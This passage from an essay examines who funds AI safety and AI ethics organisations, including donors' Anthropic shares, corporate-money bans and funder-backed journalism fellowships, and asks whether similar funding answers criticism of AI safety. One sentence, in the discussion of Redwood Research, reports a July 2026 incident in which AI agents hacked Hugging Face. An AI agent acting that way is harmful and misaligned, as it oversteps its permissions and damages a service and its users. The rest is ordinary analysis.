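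No comparable percentage exists for the ethics side, because nobody has a reliable total for the field and Humanity AI's ten members haven't published their individual shares. The available evidence suggests that a small group of foundations is important but no single one dominates. Ford and MacArthur appear repeatedly among the funders of the four American groups, yet MacArthur probably covers only about 8 percent of Data & Society's budget. The foundations also coordinate. Six of Humanity AI's ten members had joined the 2023 pledge together, so the ten may not all decide independently what to fund.

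In Europe, dependence on a few funders looks heavier. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 14 foundations and was supporting 30 organizations in June 2023, when it published *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, a review of their finances. The review found that two-thirds of these grantees also received money directly from at least one of the 14 foundations. The grantees relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding, which pays for salaries and rent and isn't tied to a project. Several worried about strategic reviews then under way at some of the foundations. Many expected that without further grants they would sharply cut or stop their AI work.

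The review is limited because its data are from February 2023, before both of the large American pledges, and because the grantees volunteered the information in no standard format. The two-thirds figure also partly reflects the sample, since organizations chosen by a pooled fund are likely to suit the foundations that pay into it. The grantees did have other sources, naming 41 philanthropic funders in all, but many small project grants don't replace a foundation that covers operating costs.

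Ethics groups therefore seem less dependent on any one donor than safety groups. But they aren't necessarily more secure, because their budgets are smaller and losing one core grant can end a programme.

### Funders that support both camps

The two pools seldom share their biggest private donors. None of Humanity AI's ten members is among the large safety funders in the table, and neither Coefficient Giving nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund is among the known donors to the four American ethics groups. In 2023, the European AI & Society Fund found a similar divide, with little contact between new foundations built on technology wealth and Europe's established ones. It named Omidyar's organizations as an exception.

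Companies and governments are more likely to have funded both sides. Microsoft was Data & Society's first backer, and its research arm once supported AI Now. Microsoft also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund supports FAR.AI. Google is a member of the same forum, and its DeepMind lab once supported AI Now. Reid Hoffman put $10 million into the 2017 ethics fund after backing OpenAI, so he could count as a private example, but only if the early OpenAI was a safety organization.

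The US National Science Foundation is the clearest public example. It has funded work at Data & Society, and it announced $20 million for AI safety research across 2023 and 2024. Coefficient Giving supplied $5 million of that.

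## Does similar funding answer the charge against AI safety?

The weak version of the reply is that money from the rich does not by itself discredit a group, because if it did, it would discredit much of AI ethics along with AI safety. The strong version is that the two camps are in the same position, so anyone who distrusts one should distrust the other just as much.

The weak version needs little evidence. Suppose someone dismisses Redwood Research because Moskovitz funds it, and then cites a report by AI Now, which has taken money from Omidyar. That support alone means the critic has to give up the rule that billionaire funding discredits a group, apply it to both groups, or name a relevant difference between them.

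Demands for consistency can be fair, and critics of the technology industry make them too. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how Google questioned the work of a watchdog, the Campaign for Accountability, because Oracle funded it and had a reason to hurt Google. Google thereby accepted that a company's money can warp research, and the paper applies the same principle to research that Google funds. Google can't easily reject that principle, though this doesn't prove that any Google-funded study is biased.

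But a demand for consistency works only on people who are inconsistent. It has no force against Sacks, who isn't defending AI Now, and limited force against Gebru, who had already worried about DAIR's own funders. She also objects to what effective altruism's donors paid for, not just to their wealth.

Either version becomes a mere *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") when the speaker concludes that the original charge is false, because both camps could have a funding problem. Even if the strong version were entirely right, it would show only that the camps deserve equal suspicion, and both could still deserve a lot of it.

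The strong version also needs far more evidence, because some billionaires' money carries more risk than others'. The risk is greater when one donor supplies most of a field's money, and the two camps seem to differ on this. Coefficient Giving supplied about 73 percent of the large safety funders' giving in 2025, while no single foundation seems to dominate the ethics side. The risk is also greater when a donor could gain or lose from what the recipients say about AI companies.

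### What the donors own

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the stake at $500 million. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the stake was worth billions. Moskovitz had also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

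The transfer goes further than Moskovitz's earlier pledge to give away any returns. But his spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares, when they will be sold or which causes will get the proceeds.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that leading AI founders can raise money without him. He also expects to have more to give if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his giving will matter most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it ties his giving to the success of the companies that worry him. Tallinn has acknowledged that investing could signal approval of Anthropic, and said this gave him pause.

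Current AI safety giving doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. Coacci reported that Moskovitz had a fortune of about $10 billion, mostly from Facebook and his software company Asana, and that the couple had put another $10 billion into their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, so the combined $20 billion could cover about ten years of giving at that rate. Some of that wealth may still be exposed to AI, since Facebook's parent company, Meta, is a major AI developer.

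Future growth depends much more on the AI companies. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the founders' 80 percent pledge was worth $37.8 billion. By the listing eight months later, it was worth $112 billion because Anthropic's value had risen, and it could fall just as easily. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that the company matches some employee donations by up to three to one. James Pollard of the Associated Press reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much they will give to AI safety.

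Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger denied that his organization is Anthropic's charitable arm, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He also said he had "basically no idea" how much money the new donors would bring.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. The main example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That grant came a year before Anthropic's listing, so it shows dependence on philanthropy more than on share prices. But Stan's argument will get stronger if Anthropic employees become major donors to the groups that check Anthropic's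 work.

Safety groups have prepared for this unevenly. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. (Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

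A refusal policy can't remove every influence. Staff at the monitoring groups often share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, and more money from those employees would strengthen that worldview. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to its growing power even apart from any conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's staff have close personal ties to organizations and communities that benefit from its grants.

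Funders of AI ethics groups bought Anthropic shares too. In early 2024, three philanthropies bought a small part of the stake that Bankman-Fried had acquired, which the bankrupt FTX was selling. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the Ford Foundation paid $5 million, the Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Omidyar Network (2024) hoped that "mission-aligned investors" would help protect Anthropic's commitment to safety. Moskovitz gives much the same reason for his own investment.

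The buyers were also investing the money rather than giving it away. Mike Kubzansky, the Omidyar Network's chief executive, described the kind of investor he had in mind as "there for the returns, but also for the impact considerations". The three philanthropies got no special terms, and all acknowledged that their reputations might make Anthropic look more responsible than it was. They said they would sell if Anthropic didn't live up to its values.

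These purchases are good evidence for the strong version. The conservative Daily Wire's *Liberal Foundation Called Out By JD Vance Has Stake In AI Company* used Ford's shares to attack the foundation. But Moskovitz and Tuna's $500 million was a hundred times what Ford paid and more than three hundred times what the Omidyar Network paid. Ford's $5 million was about 0.03 percent of its endowment. Even if the shares had since grown fiftyfold, they would be worth $250 million, less than 2 percent of the endowment.

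Large endowments usually hold a broad mix of investments, so Ford and MacArthur probably own shares in other AI companies through funds. They would lose money if AI stocks crashed, but they would have little reason to favour one AI company over another, and their grants to AI ethics groups could continue.

### Do safety groups go easy on the companies?

AI safety groups often oppose the companies from which their donors might profit, which is a better defense than pointing to Ford's funding of AI ethics groups. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in late 2024 that several grantees regularly criticized leading AI companies, and that groups it funded often proposed rules nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. They also said that many grantees disagreed with the funder, some about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all.

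Moskovitz has taken a similar position. He told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". If the company took his advice, the Anthropic stake he gave away might well lose value.

This is decent evidence against the idea that the money simply buys praise for AI companies, but weaker evidence against a preference for Anthropic. A group could often criticize OpenAI and still go easy on Anthropic, and strict rules could suit a company that already spends heavily on safety. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how the same grantees treat the two companies, especially when a proposed rule would cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

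According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". This is hard to test from outside because Coefficient Giving turns down most proposals, for many reasons, and its staff say that outsiders usually guess the reason wrong.

Donors' preferences shape the grants in at least one documented way. Good Ventures told Coefficient Giving's staff that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work. The staff told critics that other donors could pay for such work and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Good Ventures' preference looks political rather than financial, but it shows that living donors can limit what the dominant funder supports, whether or not they hold shares.

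### Does refusing corporate money make a group independent?

Ethics groups usually defend their independence by pointing to the companies whose money they refuse. The AI Now Institute has taken no corporate donations since it became an independent organization in mid-2022. It says that its grants are generally not earmarked for specific projects and that no funder dictates its research or findings. DAIR defines its independence as freedom from Big Tech's influence.

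The defence makes sense historically, because the complaint was first about industry money. Abdalla and Abdalla's 2021 paper compares large technology companies, including OpenAI, with the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, tobacco companies funded independent research on smoking and health through a council that appeared impartial. Much of the research was good, but most of it was unrelated to smoking's effects on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous.

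The paper found similar ties between technology companies and AI research. NeurIPS had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organizer with a current or recent position at such a company. The exception, a workshop on finance, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. FAccT, a conference about technology's effects on society, had taken Big Tech money in each of its three years. Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the companies meant to distort research. Documents from lawsuits had revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, but nobody had comparable documents from the technology companies.

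They did argue that disclosure is not enough, and favoured cutting or severely limiting financial ties between researchers and industry. AI Now's ban on corporate donations comes close to this. It addresses the most obvious conflict, in which a company pays for research that could hurt its sales.

It protects much less against foundations. Ford doesn't sell chatbots, so it has little commercial reason to want gentle reports about them. But the tobacco council's main power was choosing which questions got money, and a foundation has that power even if it has no product to protect. Unearmarked grants reduce that power but don't end it, because the foundation still decides whether to renew them. The promise about earmarking also has exceptions, since MacArthur's $2 million grant to AI Now was for work on national security. Nor does AI Now's ban cover its donors' investments. Ford and the Omidyar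 Network have both supported AI Now while investing in Anthropic.

AI Now's statement that funders don't influence its findings is only an assurance, as are similar statements from safety groups. METR, like AI Now, refuses money from AI companies and deserves about the same credit for it. Funding rules vary from group to group, and some of the groups with strict rules work on AI safety.

### Two ways to pay a journalist

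Journalism allows a closer comparison, because funders linked to each camp pay reporters to cover technology. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, places mostly early-career journalists in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving. Since 2023, the Omidyar Network has run Reporters in Residence, a program for experienced freelancers.

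| | Tarbell fellowships | Reporters in Residence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Tarbell pays the fellow's salary | $8,000 a month for six months, plus $2,000 for travel |
| Placement | Inside a newsroom | Freelance, with one story a month for any outlet |
| Size | 16 fellows in 2025, up from seven in 2024 | Up to five reporters in the winter 2026 class |
| Disclosure | NBC added a note after a complaint | The published terms set no rule |
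| Editorial control | The newsroom and the fellow | The reporter |

The Omidyar pay figures come from *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, an AI-written job listing on an effective altruism website. Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists 33 past participants. One of them, Brian Merchant, is now also journalist-in-residence at AI Now, which the Omidyar Network has funded.

Both programmes promise that the funder won't control the stories. Tarbell's fellows work under the newsroom's own editors, who provide a daily check on that promise. Omidyar's reporters keep control of their work, but they also get access to the funder's staff and partners, who could become sources or suggest what to cover. Omidyar Network (2025) requires stories paid for by its separate Tech Journalism Fund to credit the fund publicly, but the announcement includes no such requirement for the reporters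 in residence.

The complaint against Tarbell came from OpenAI. In late 2025, NBC News reported that the company had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the institute is one of Tarbell's donors. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said that OpenAI was attacking the reporting's funding "instead of addressing the factual findings". Coefficient Giving said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

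Crosson is right that a donor's identity doesn't make a story false. But OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because readers needed to know that a group in the story helped pay for the fellowship.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader complaint. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It did not compare their articles with those of other AI reporters, so it can't show that the fellowship changed the coverage. Its examples also include deepfakes, biased models and data centres' energy use, which are closer to the ethics camp's usual concerns.

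The complaint about Omidyar's journalism money concerned a different arrangement, in which the Omidyar Network directly funded a newspaper series. The Guardian launched the series, "Reworked", about AI and work, in February 2026. Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar* reported that the series did not at first disclose the Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares. The Guardian later added a note that disclosed the share purchase but not its size. A director at the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, called failure to disclose such conflicts a clear violation of journalistic ethics.

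The Daily Caller News Foundation is a partisan source, and it dates the Omidyar Network's founding to 2024, two decades too late. But the Guardian's own note confirms that the funder had bought the shares. The newspaper answered that the series was "fully and completely editorially independent from its funding sources", and the Omidyar Network pointed to its public guidance on journalism funding. Tarbell and Coefficient Giving had given nearly the same answers.

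The strong version of the reply is persuasive here. Both funders paid for journalism on subjects they care about and promised independence, and in both cases readers learned late of a relevant tie. Neither complaint identified a sentence that a donor had changed. Anyone who objects to Tarbell on principle should also object to the Omidyar money. The Guardian has hosted a Tarbell fellow and accepted Omidyar money.

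Tani thought editors should hesitate before hosting journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow but published none of the fellow's work. He asked a leading expert on media ethics in nonprofits about the arrangement, but the expert declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.
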